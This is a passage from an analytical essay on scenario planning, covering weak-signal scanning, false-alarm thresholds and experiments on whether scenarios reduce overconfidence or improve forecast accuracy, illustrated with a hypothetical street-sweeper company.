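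Scenario planners call a signal weak because it is early and ambiguous, but it may still be strong evidence. The parts-order signal is four times as likely in tough times as otherwise, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80 per cent in the experiment. Augenblick and colleagues' fitted curve implies that people would treat it as only about three times as likely, so the managers would put the probability of tough times at roughly 44 per cent instead of 50. They would probably overreact, however, to a rumour that is barely more common in tough times than in good ones. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones, and a company choosing signals for its dashboard may well do the same.

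In the experiment, people knew how accurate each signal was. A company has to estimate this, so its errors could be larger.

### False alarms and thresholds

The more indicators a company watches, the more false alarms it will have. Suppose its radar has 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going off in any quarter when nothing is wrong. The chance that none goes off is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent in a quarter and 98 per cent over a year. If every alarm leads to an emergency meeting, managers will soon stop attending.

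The obvious remedy is to wait until several indicators agree, but this also delays real warnings. Suppose five of the 20 indicators concern tough times, and each has a 30 per cent chance of going off in a quarter when tough times really are on the way:

| Indicators needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm per quarter | Chance of a true alarm per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 83% |
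| Two of five | 2% | 47% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 16% |

If the company waits for two indicators, it avoids most false alarms but will often learn of real trouble a quarter or two late. In practice, this works less well than the table suggests, because a single event, such as a strike at a parts supplier, could set off three indicators at once even when city budgets are healthy.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on how it plans to respond. Bengston explains that Day and Schoemaker distinguish three responses. A company can watch and wait when little is at stake or uncertainty is high, investigate when inaction would do more harm, or commit itself when several signals converge. At the sweeper company, one indicator could be enough for the sales manager to telephone ten city buyers, since a false alarm would waste only an afternoon, but the company should require much more evidence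 before it cancels a plant.

Timing makes the choice harder. *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2009) opens with the 2007 collapse of the American subprime mortgage market. Schoemaker and Day find danger signs as early as 2001, when Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, warned about lenders who were luring people with poor credit into mortgages they couldn't afford. A bank that left the market that year would have given up years of profit, and its shareholders might have replaced the managers long before the collapse. The article also names several people whose warnings came true, but a fair test would include those who wrongly predicted a crash in those years.

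### Misread signals and signals that fit no scenario

In *Why We Miss the Signs* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Schoemaker and Day argue that decision-makers usually see the signals but jump to the most convenient explanation. Schoemaker and Phadnis give the example of a submarine captain returning to port on 7 December 1941, who heard muffled explosions from the Japanese air attack on the naval base and told his lieutenant commander that workers must be blasting the new road from Pearl Harbor to Honolulu.

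Unlike the captain, who had no reason to want a road, managers who have staked their careers on a new plant have a reason to prefer one explanation. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes, makes this worse. If orders fall, the sales manager can blame late budgets, bad weather or a trade fair that moved to the autumn. The company can make such excuses harder by writing down, before the figures arrive, what would count as evidence for and against each scenario. It can also have someone argue against the current plan. The British armed forces, for example, use "red teams" to collect disconcerting information about a plan and present it to the leaders.

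Scenarios may narrow what managers notice. Rowe and colleagues relay the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's objection that scenario planning encourages managers to wait for events they have already imagined, which can make them slower to react to anything else. The sweeper company has indicators for city budgets, contractors and European manufacturers. If a start-up began testing small robots that sweep pavements at night, managers might not read a report about the tests because no scenario mentions such robots.

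Schoemaker and Phadnis think signals that fit no scenario can be the most valuable, because they suggest that the scenarios need revision. They argue that a full analysis of such signals might have warned organisations such as Shell before the Berlin Wall fell. But any large collection of odd facts will contain some that seem, in hindsight, to have predicted an event. Rowe and colleagues also note that people readily find patterns where none exist. People have least to check a pattern against in the "fits nothing" column. The team could review the column twice a year and draft a new scenario only if several reports from unrelated sources might have the same cause.

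Rowe and colleagues propose instead that the team write a wider range of scenarios, both good and bad, and ask what evidence should already be visible if each were beginning. This would give scanners more to look for, including signs of the pavement robots if somebody had thought to put them in a scenario. However, a longer list of indicators would also produce more false alarms. And the method can't help with futures that leave no trace in the present, which Rowe and colleagues regard as the most profound source of uncertainty.

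### Does scanning give earlier or better warning?

Supporters of scanning mostly rely on experience. Schoemaker and Day judge that fewer than 20 per cent of global firms have enough capacity to spot, interpret and act on weak signals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* draws on its authors' work with dozens of companies and says that organisations that actively look for signals are better prepared and recover faster. Bengston considers the value of formal scanning in business well established. None of these claims is backed by a comparison of when companies with and without a radar noticed the same change, or of how often their warnings were wrong.

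A company could start collecting this evidence itself by recording the date of each alarm and the probability it gave to the scenario, then checking later what happened. It could also ask forecasters how likely each indicator is to appear by a given date.

Recent research on automated scanning does not always measure the quality of the warnings. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs built at Newcastle University to look for new medical technologies. The first sends many searches to Google News, removes duplicates and ranks the articles. The second moves documents up the list if they are similar to a few that a reviewer has marked as relevant.

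On records from past scans, the second program could in theory have saved reviewers about 65 per cent of their reading while still finding 95 per cent of the relevant documents, provided they knew when they had reached 95 per cent. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rule for deciding when to stop, the saving fell to 20 per cent. That could still let a small team scan more sources, but it doesn't show that the team would hear of a new technology any earlier. A program that favours documents similar to those already marked as relevant may also rank an unfamiliar signal near the bottom.

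In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test the harder task of finding the signals. They took 25 established topics in AI research, such as large language models, and looked for lines of work that were rare at first, grew between 2019 and 2023, and became clearly more prominent in 2024. Two researchers checked these, and 66 remained, including the development of language models that retrieve documents before they answer. Seven AI systems then had to name the early signals for each topic, using only evidence from before 2024.

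The systems did badly. The best system's ten most confident suggestions for each topic and type of signal covered 18.5 per cent of the signals on average. On a stricter score, which also penalises wrong suggestions, no system exceeded 10.1 per cent. Many suggestions were too general or were about a neighbouring problem.

These scores may be too low, because two reviewers judged 57 and 49 per cent of a sample of the "wrong" suggestions to be plausible signals. But a company would call a plausible signal that leads nowhere a false alarm. The scores may also be too high, because the training data for some of the models included text written after 2023, which may have revealed what happened. Zhou and colleagues also gave the systems the topics that had become important, an advantage no real scanner has. They did not compare the systems with human experts, who might have done no better, and stronger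 models have appeared since.

More searching did not reliably improve coverage. One system covered 7 per cent of the signals with no searches, 18 per cent with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10 per cent with no limit.

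## Whether scenarios reduce overconfidence and change minds

By 1981, 38 per cent of companies in the Fortune 1000, the largest American firms, reported using scenarios. Experiments on whether scenarios change people's judgement came later and are still few. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three, all with students, before running their own with working experts. The researchers in these experiments measured people's confidence, the width of their forecast ranges and their choices, but not whether the forecasts came true.

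### Why a detailed story seems likely

Suppose someone on the sweeper company's team tells a story in which European rivals open their factory in Ohio, sign up American dealers, win contracts in several large cities and start a price war, and the company's sales fall by a third. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the chance that the first two both happen is 64 per cent. The chance falls to 51 per cent for the first three steps and to about 33 per cent (0.8⁵) for all five.

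Every step makes the story less probable, but it can also make it more convincing, because the listener can now see how the company would lose those sales. Judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1983, tested professional forecasters for it. They asked some how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would then be broken off. The second group's average answer was more than three times as high, although every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

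*Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) describes the conjunction fallacy as a reliable part of people's probability judgements, which researchers have observed for at least 40 years. Its rate varies widely, from 80 per cent or more of judgements for some events to hardly any for others. A scenario writer therefore can't assume that more detail will always make a story easier to believe.

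The 33 per cent is also only the chance of this story. The company's sales could fall by a third for other reasons, such as cities cutting their budgets, so the fall is more likely than the story. A manager who dismisses the fall because she doubts that any dealer would defect makes the opposite mistake and underestimates the risk.

### Using one bias against another

Suppose a company has sales of $80 million a year. Its sales manager expects $100 million in ten years and is 90 per cent sure that the figure will be between $90 million and $115 million. She has probably anchored on today's sales, and the futures she easily imagines look much like the present. A fall to $53 million is so far outside her range that she would give it perhaps a 1 per cent chance.

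In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker suggests that the psychological benefit of scenario planning comes from using one set of biases, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counteract another, such as overconfidence. The story about the Ohio factory makes the fall seem more likely than it is, which offsets the manager's tendency to underestimate its likelihood. The story may also help by giving her a second anchor, well below today's sales, and a memorable bad future that will come to mind the next time somebody asks for a forecast. She might now widen her range to $50–120 million.

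But two errors cancel out only if they are about the same size. Suppose the true chance of such a fall is 10 per cent. If the story moves the manager's estimate from 1 per cent to 12 per cent, it becomes much more accurate. If the story moves it to 30 per cent, she was 9 points too low and is now 20 points too high. The strength of the conjunction fallacy varies so much from one set of events to another that the team can't know in advance which result the story will produce.

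Considering several scenarios can make the manager's probabilities incoherent. She might find each of three stories so convincing that she gives each a 50 per cent chance, for a total of 150 per cent, although no more than one of them can happen. Schoemaker devoted two of the four experiments in his article to whether people's beliefs are internally coherent. If a team tells her only about disasters, she will lower the bottom of her range but not raise the top, so the team should include at least one future in which the company sells far more than she expects.

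### Wider ranges in one experiment, higher confidence in another

Schoemaker's other two experiments tested whether scenarios affect confidence ranges. MBA students chose strategic issues that interested them and forecast related figures, such as a profit margin or a market share. According to *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025), each student gave a best estimate for a future date, assuming business as usual, and a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. They did this before and after a scenario exercise, and the ranges were wider the second time.

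This is what Schoemaker's theory predicts, but he had no control group. Anyone who thinks about a question for a few hours may notice more ways to be wrong, with or without scenarios. The students could also have guessed what their teacher hoped to see, since a course on scenarios stresses that the future is uncertain. A group that spent the same time on an ordinary market analysis would have shown how much of the widening came from the scenarios.

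In a note to his 1995 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schoemaker reports that people's ranges sometimes shrank when they had to give reasons for extreme outcomes, because they did not believe their own reasons. Suppose the sales manager has to explain how sales could fall to $20 million. She writes that cities might stop sweeping their streets, decides that this is absurd, and concludes that sales could not fall nearly so far. Although earlier research had suggested that thinking of reasons usually improves calibration, a far-fetched story can leave people more certain than before, which limits the theory. A team would probably do better to build a believable chain of events and see where it leads than to pick a frightening number and try to justify it.

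Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) ran a larger experiment with a control group, reported in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*. They asked 186 psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next 50 years. Before forecasting a quantity, students read zero, one or two scenarios describing how it might change.

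Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than students who had read none. Two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than one, which counts against the idea that contradictory scenarios make people humble. A student who knows little about murder in Chicago may feel he has learned twice as much from two stories about it as from one, even if the stories conflict.

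Kuhn and Sniezek also measured what they called subjective uncertainty, using ranges like Schoemaker's. The number and type of scenarios affected this uncertainty, although an extra, conflicting scenario had no effect on confidence. The results can differ because the two measures cover different things. After reading about the Ohio factory, the sales manager might feel much surer that she understands the causes at work in her market and still give a wider range for the sales they might produce.

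The experiment has its own weaknesses as a test of scenario planning. The students read someone else's short descriptions of subjects they had no particular reason to care about, and they had no decision to make.

### Framing and self-rated decisions

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied decisions rather than forecasts. They examined whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency for people's choices to depend on how the same facts are worded. For example, a board might approve a plan that keeps 60 of 100 jobs but reject the same plan if told that it cuts 40.

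In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf found that scenario planning reduced this bias, and that it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. The comparison with other tools is a strength, because using any structured method may make people think harder.

The result on framing is better evidence than the result on decision quality, which Phadnis and colleagues point out was self-reported. Students who have just worked through several futures have good reason to feel that they decided carefully, and would probably feel the same if they had chosen badly. The framing result doesn't depend on the students' opinion of themselves, but it shows only that their decisions were consistent, which doesn't make them good. A board that rejects a plan under both descriptions is free of framing bias but may still have rejected its best plan.

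### Transport experts at three workshops

Phadnis and colleagues ran three field studies with experts who plan or use American freight transport, including company owners, senior transport managers and government planners. The hosts were a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency, and each wanted advice on what to build for the next 30 years. Each host invited the experts and told them it would consider their views.

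A few days before the workshop, the experts filled in a questionnaire about which investments the agency should make and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario, at random within each type of organisation, and sent a brochure describing it. At the workshop, the experts met in groups, one for each scenario. They watched a video about their scenario, discussed it and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in that future. They also vetoed one to three investments as wasteful. They answered the questionnaire again before lunch. In the afternoon, they saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' votes, discussed which investments were useful in most futures, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

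At the port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after all the scenarios. Yet 198 of the 285 judgements (69.5 per cent) had changed, meaning that the expert gave different advice, a different level of confidence, or both. At the state department, 55.1 per cent of 343 judgements changed, and the overall pattern of confidence again stayed much the same. Some experts became surer and others less sure, and the changes cancelled out. An article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review says that participants' confidence "never wavered", which is true only of the average.

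The 69.5 per cent is hard to interpret without a control group. The port's experts had 14 possible answers for each investment (yes or no, with seven levels of confidence), and few people would answer 15 such questions in exactly the same way a few days apart. The state department's questionnaire had only eight combinations of advice and confidence, apart from "do not know", and fewer answers changed. We would expect that difference if many of the changes were noise, though it could also be because the experts and the agency were different.

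The direction of the changes is better evidence that the scenarios had an effect. After the experts at the port worked with one scenario, 47 per cent of their changed judgements became more favourable to the investment and 53 per cent became less favourable. Among investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of changed judgements became more favourable. Among those it had found wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. Random inconsistency would not produce this pattern. However, the test is partly circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful. If several people had come to like a railway project for reasons unrelated to the scenario, they would have both voted for it and rated it more highly afterwards.

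The result could also reflect bias. The questionnaire asked what the agency should build for the next 30 years, whatever those years might bring. Experts had been assigned scenarios largely by chance, so being given one was no evidence that it was likely. An expert who moved towards investments that suited her scenario may have learned something useful about them, but she may also have given too much weight to the one story she had spent the morning on. Schoemaker's method risks creating this new bias. It was therefore important that everyone saw the other scenarios in the afternoon, and a company that shows its managers only one vivid scenario could do more harm than good.

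The experts who were surest at the start changed their judgements least. After one scenario at the port, experts changed only 19 of the 52 judgements they had called certain (37 per cent), compared with 76 per cent of the rest. Part of this difference comes from the scale, since a person who is already certain can't become more certain. Phadnis and colleagues also suggest that confident people may dismiss a scenario that contradicts what they expect. They conclude that scenarios for senior executives may need to be very elaborate, with strong arguments for how each future could come about. The added detail may well persuade executives, but each extra event also makes the scenario less probable.

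### A shift towards flexible investments

In the third study, 27 experts at the federal agency chose among four ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and decide later. Their 351 recommendations, before the workshop and after all the scenarios, divided as follows:

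| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible: build specific projects | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible: allocate funds only | 7% | 11% |

This appears to be the group that Schoemaker and Phadnis had in mind when they wrote that scenarios moved transport experts towards staged projects. The shift is the clearest change of preference in the three studies, and Phadnis and colleagues found that the movement in the first and third options was too large to attribute to chance. But their test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, even though each expert made 13 of them. If five or six experts had come to favour flexibility and applied that view to every recommendation, they could have produced much of the shift.

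The questionnaire also stated how flexible each option was. After a day of hearing about several different futures, the experts could easily have guessed which answer the organisers would find sensible. They also would not have to defend their recommendations to a board or bear the cost of keeping options open. Even so, half of the recommendations were for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that American roads and bridges were in such poor condition that the experts may have wanted to start building at once under any scenario.

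### Why the results differ

These experiments measured different kinds of confidence, so the findings that scenarios lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged do not contradict one another. Schoemaker measured the width of a range around a number. Kuhn and Sniezek found higher confidence in a forecast, and Phadnis and colleagues asked how sure people were about a recommendation. The sales manager could widen her range for sales from $90–115 million to $50–120 million and, for that reason, become surer that the company should expand its plant in stages. She would then appear less confident on Schoemaker's measure and more confident on that of Phadnis and colleagues, without being inconsistent.

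The participants also knew different amounts about their subjects. An MBA student who picks a market share to forecast probably has some experience of the business, so a scenario mostly adds what he has overlooked. A psychology student thinking about Chicago in 50 years' time may know little about it beyond the scenario. The transport experts had spent their careers on the subject and could compare a new scenario with what they had already seen. Phadnis and colleagues mention familiarity and the lack of a control group in Schoemaker's experiment as possible reasons why the two student experiments had conflicting results.

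Another difference is how much work people did on the scenarios. Someone who builds a chain of events can discover that her forecast depends on a weak assumption, while someone who reads a finished story may simply accept it. The transport experts fall between the two, since they received finished scenarios but spent hours working out what each future would mean for their region. No one has separated these explanations by having some people write scenarios and others read the same ones, then asking both groups the same questions. The experiment would be cheap, and companies could use the result to decide whether to take managers away from their work for two days or just give them well-written scenarios to read.

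The evidence is still too limited to support a general claim that scenarios offset overconfidence, such as the one Chermack and colleagues made in 2026. Schoemaker and Phadnis were both co-authors of that article, although average confidence at the port barely changed between Phadnis's first and last questionnaires.

### The dispute over replication

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that they ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and failed to reproduce his finding. They add that Phadnis and colleagues did not reproduce it either, and conclude that scenarios may not work through the conjunction fallacy. They give no figures for their own experiment, so readers can't tell whether they found no widening or just less than Schoemaker did.

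Schoemaker objected, and in a reply Derbyshire and colleagues agreed that he had never tested the conjunction fallacy directly. He had observed wider ranges and suggested the fallacy as an explanation. But they complained that his 1993 article left out details that later researchers needed to compare their studies with his.

They also defended their use of the transport studies by distinguishing direct replication, which repeats the original experiment as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different method. Conceptual replications make sense for scenario planning, because no two companies use it in the same way. However, they have to measure something the theory predicts. Schoemaker's theory predicts wider ranges, and Phadnis and colleagues did not ask for ranges. Derbyshire and colleagues also treat writing narratives as common to both studies,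 but the transport experts didn't write theirs. The workshops are therefore evidence against a broad claim that scenarios make experts less sure of themselves, but hardly any evidence against the conjunction fallacy.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask one group how likely the sweeper company is to lose a third of its sales, and another how likely the whole story about the Ohio factory is. If the second group gave the higher figure, the story would have produced the fallacy. The researchers could then test whether the stories that produced the strongest fallacy also widened people's ranges the most. If those stories didn't, something else must be widening the ranges.

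### Asking for surprising values

When a team decides how extreme the outcomes of an uncertainty should be, scenario planners usually ask for extreme values that are still plausible. They believe that "plausible" invites bolder answers than "probable". Derbyshire and colleagues tested this belief in a 2025 experiment, which covered only this small part of the procedure.

The participants were 264 native English speakers with degrees, recruited through a website and paid £3 each. They saw diagrams of the forces affecting British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, together with the current figures (£264,244 for the median house and 2,989 deaths a month in England). They then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead. They were randomly assigned instructions that asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values, and each diagram they saw was randomly either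 simple or complex.

Depending on the diagram, the average gap between the high and low values for house prices was £66,000 to £85,000 with "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 with "plausible", and £174,000 to £213,000 with "surprising". "Plausible" broadened people's thinking a little at best, while "surprising" roughly doubled the range.

The figures for deaths are much less clear. With the simple diagram, people asked for surprising values gave ranges averaging almost 40,000 deaths, ten times the average for people asked for plausible values. But the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied, was over 120,000, so a few very large guesses probably account for most of the difference. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" ranges were slightly narrower than the "plausible" ones.

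Everyone in this experiment saw a scenario diagram, so it compares three instructions and can't show what scenarios add. It also doesn't show that anyone's expectations changed. A person who is asked for a surprising house price and answers £400,000 has followed the instructions, and may still think that price as unlikely as before. A planning team can still use the finding. If the sweeper company's managers give timid outcomes when asked what is plausible, the team can easily ask them what figure would surprise them.

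### Switching to a new strategy

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied people who stick with a strategy after it has stopped working. Participants played several rounds of a business simulation in which they could succeed only by changing strategy. Some did an exercise that asked them to imagine different futures for the industry. These players were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and as a result more likely to switch to the winning one.

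This goes further than the other experiments because the game had a right answer and the scenarios helped people find it. But the right answer was always to switch. If imagining several futures merely makes people restless, they would do well in this game but switch needlessly in one where the old strategy kept working. Healey and Hodgkinson could settle this by running the exercise with both versions of the game. If scenarios improve judgement, players who use them should switch more often than other players only when the old strategy stops working.

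The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy. The port's most confident experts were also the hardest to persuade, so in both studies scenarios had the least effect on the people who may need them most. If a sweeper company has grown for ten years by selling large diesel machines, an afternoon with three scenarios probably won't change its sales director's mind about them.

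### When a changed mind is a better one

Changing a judgement or making it less confident does not necessarily improve it. If the port's experts were right about 81 per cent of the time, an average confidence of 0.81 was what they should have reported, and a workshop that lowered it would have made it less accurate.

A preference for flexibility isn't necessarily an improvement either. Suppose the sweeper company faces only two possible futures, gradual adjustment and tough times. Expanding the plant in stages earns $6 million less than expanding it all at once under gradual adjustment, but $12 million more in tough times. Staging therefore earns more on average only if the chance of tough times is above one in three. If the chance is one in ten, managers persuaded by a workshop to expand in stages will cost the company an average of $4.2 million.

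A company can at least find out whether its workshops change managers' judgements. It could ask 40 managers to write down their recommendations and how sure they are, then randomly assign 20 to a workshop in March and the other 20 to one in April. All 40 would answer the same questions again at the end of March. If 70 per cent of the first group's judgements had changed and 50 per cent of the second group's, the workshop would account for about 20 percentage points of the change and ordinary inconsistency for the other 50. The estimate would be rough with so few managers, but the company would have a control group, which the port lacked.

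## Whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate

Most researchers test a forecast's accuracy by waiting for the outcome, which takes years if the question is about the distant future. Some invent the data so that they already know the right answer. Others check whether a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability, which doesn't require an outcome.

Researchers have tested scenarios in all of these ways, with mixed results. Scenarios made forecasts clearly worse in one experiment, while a short course in scenario thinking made them slightly better in another.

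### Six products and 68 students

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) studied demand forecasting, which many companies do every month. They showed six graphs to 68 business students who were completing a forecasting course. Each graph showed 20 weeks of past demand for a phone or tablet, and the students were asked to forecast demand in week 21.

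The researchers had generated the demand figures with a formula. Each week's demand was 125 units plus or minus a random amount, with a standard deviation of 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three. There was no trend, so the best forecast was always 125.

The students were randomly assigned to three groups. One group of 23 received only the graphs. Another 23 also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the remaining 22 read more strongly worded versions. For one phone, the optimistic scenario described an attractive, well-priced model that might sell better in the current economy. The pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

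The students then divided a production capacity of 750 units among the six products. The table shows the average error of their forecasts, the average chance that a product would not run out, and the total sales that their plans could expect:

| Group | Average error (units) | Chance of meeting demand | Expected sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Graphs and weak scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
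| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

Scenarios made the average error about 40 per cent larger. The small difference between the weak and strong versions could easily be chance. A commercial forecasting program, using only the 20 past figures, had an average error of 10.7, so even the students without scenarios did rather badly. For the phone with the supplier dispute, simply averaging the 20 figures would have given a forecast of 122, which was off by three.

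The scenarios also did not make the students less overconfident. The students estimated how likely demand was to fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and Goodwin and colleagues used these answers to work out how much variation each student expected. On average, all three groups answered as if the standard deviation were about five or six units, when it was 12.5 or 25. A forecaster who expected a standard deviation of five would be almost 80 per cent sure of being within 5 per cent. The true chance, even for a forecast of exactly 125, was 38 per cent for the steadier products and 20 per cent for the others. Only six of the 408 answers implied too much variation.

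The worse forecasts seem to explain the worse production plans. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the program's and made every plan use the full capacity, the groups no longer differed reliably. Yet the students who had received scenarios rated them useful for constructing forecasts, with averages of 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5. This is a good reason to be wary of studies that ask people whether scenarios improved their decisions.

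### Following the latest figure

Like people in earlier studies who forecast from graphs without a trend, these students gave too much weight to the last point. For the steadier products, if demand in week 20 was 10 units above the product's average, students without scenarios tended to forecast about 11 units too high. Students with scenarios tended to forecast about 15 units too high, so they were extending the rise beyond its week 20 level.

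Goodwin and colleagues think the students adopted whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other. In the example, demand for the phone had dropped to 99 in week 20. When a student notices the drop and then reads about the supplier dispute, the dispute seems to explain it, and the optimistic scenario no longer seems to fit. If demand had instead jumped to 150, the phone's attractive design and price would have explained that equally well. The researchers provided two opposing scenarios to draw attention to extremes in both directions, but if they are right, each student in effect used only one.

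The account fits the pattern of errors, but nobody asked the students which scenario they had relied on. The errors could also have arisen because both scenarios suggested that demand might soon change. A student who expects change is more likely to mistake a random drop for the start of a decline, even if she gives both scenarios equal weight.

The test also put scenarios at a disadvantage, because they had no effect on the formula that produced the demand figures. In a real company, a dispute over a key part could well reduce sales, and a forecaster who ignored it would be less accurate. In the experiment, using the stories could only make the students' forecasts worse. This is good evidence that people give weight to irrelevant stories, but it is less useful for judging scenarios that give managers new information. However, many pairs of best and worst cases resemble the ones in the experiment,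 because managers learn little from them beyond the fact that things could go well or badly.

Goodwin and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments that also found no benefit. In 1987 Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle-ground scenarios along with past figures. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Önkal and colleagues found in 2013 that confidence also rose when people gave a range instead of a single number. Kuhn and Sniezek's students, who had no past figures, also became more confident after reading scenarios.

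People don't always favour the scenario that matches the data. Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000) found that when people predict how long their own tasks will take, they concentrate on optimistic scenarios and disregard pessimistic ones. A sales manager forecasting the results of her own plan might do the same, even after a bad quarter.

Seeing a best and a worst case together could also cause a contrast effect, in which each makes the other look more extreme. A 10 per cent fall in sales may sound serious on its own but mild to someone who has just read about a collapse. If a manager gives a separate estimate for each case, contrast would widen the range between them. That would help if her range was too narrow, but the extra width would come from which stories she read together and in what order, not from anything she had learned about the market. The 68 students gave only one forecast per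 product, so we can't tell from their answers whether this happened.

Goodwin and colleagues suggest asking people to write their own scenarios, appointing a devil's advocate, or having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic cases. Separate groups would at least stop people from ignoring half the material. But the transport experts at the port each spent a morning on one scenario and moved towards the investments that suited it, so somebody would still have to reconcile the groups' answers.

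### Probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent

Suppose the sweeper company's sales manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that sales will fall by a third. The team then asks her about four ways this could happen: cities cut their budgets, Europeans open a factory, contractors keep old machines running, or a truck maker launches an electric sweeper. Each sounds possible, so she gives each an 8 per cent chance. If only one of them can be the main cause, her estimates now add up to a 32 per cent chance of the same fall.

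Psychologists call this unpacking. The higher figure may be right, because she may have forgotten about the truck makers when she gave the first one. But if she still sees a 90 per cent chance that sales will not fall by a third, her probabilities add up to 122 per cent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts for this mistake and reports the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on almost 20 years of scored forecasts. One exercise was about the possible break-up of Canada, at a time when Quebec was considering independence, and another was about the Japanese economy.

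In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes the Canadian exercise. When Tetlock asked experts a simple question about the country's future, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. He then had them work through branching futures that combined election results, a referendum, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Their probabilities for these added up to 1.58 on average.

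Tetlock had sorted the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but in this exercise they did much worse than hedgehogs, giving probabilities that added up to 2.09 instead of 1.

The openness that usually helped the foxes probably hurt them here. When events proved them wrong, foxes changed their views by 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule requires, and hedgehogs by only 19 per cent. Someone who learns readily from events may also be easily moved by a vivid story, even though an invented story is not evidence that it will happen. The hedgehogs' tendency to dismiss the strange futures protected them.

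LeCompte writes in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* that imagining a scenario also had more effect on specialists than on other professionals. Specialists can supply the details that make a story convincing. An expert on Canada can picture how Alberta and the Atlantic provinces would react if Quebec left, while an expert on Japan may not think of those reactions. This is awkward for scenario planners, because a company that wants a good workshop will invite knowledgeable, open-minded people.

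### Whether the experts became less accurate

Because the probabilities add up to 158 per cent, some must be too high, but the total alone can't show which. The usual remedy is to divide each by the total, so that they add up to 100 per cent again. If imagining the futures had inflated every probability in the same proportion, this would restore the experts' original estimates.

Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent doesn't restore the original forecast, because scenario exercises inflate the probabilities of change more than the probability that things stay the same. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 90 per cent chance of staying together and a 10 per cent chance of breaking up. After the exercise, she still gives 90 per cent to staying together, but her probabilities for the various kinds of break-up add up to 68 per cent. Dividing by 1.58 makes her probabilities coherent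 again, but it leaves 57 per cent for staying together and 43 per cent for a break-up. Canada stayed together, so the squared error of her break-up forecast has risen from 0.01 to 0.18.

When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities did not add up to one, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the probabilities they had formed during the exercise. Collins reports that after this adjustment the foxes' accuracy had fallen to the level of the hedgehogs. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), concludes that the exercise raised experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and that scenario consultants seem overconfident about their method.

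There is less evidence on accuracy than Caplan's summary suggests, and LeCompte describes it as limited. It comes from exercises on two countries, one of them Canada, where Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If a few tens of thousands of voters had changed their minds, the experts who had become more worried about a break-up might have scored better than those who had not. The finding that the experts' probabilities were incoherent is much more secure, because it doesn't depend on how Quebec voted.

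The exercises' one benefit was to weaken hindsight bias. When experts imagined how the past could have gone differently, they remembered their own forecasts more accurately, though still imperfectly. Tetlock says that such stories can "reconnect us to our past states of ignorance". This could improve later forecasts, since a forecaster who believes she was right all along has no reason to change her methods. But unpacking the past, like unpacking the future, led experts to give probabilities that added up to much more than one.

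### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

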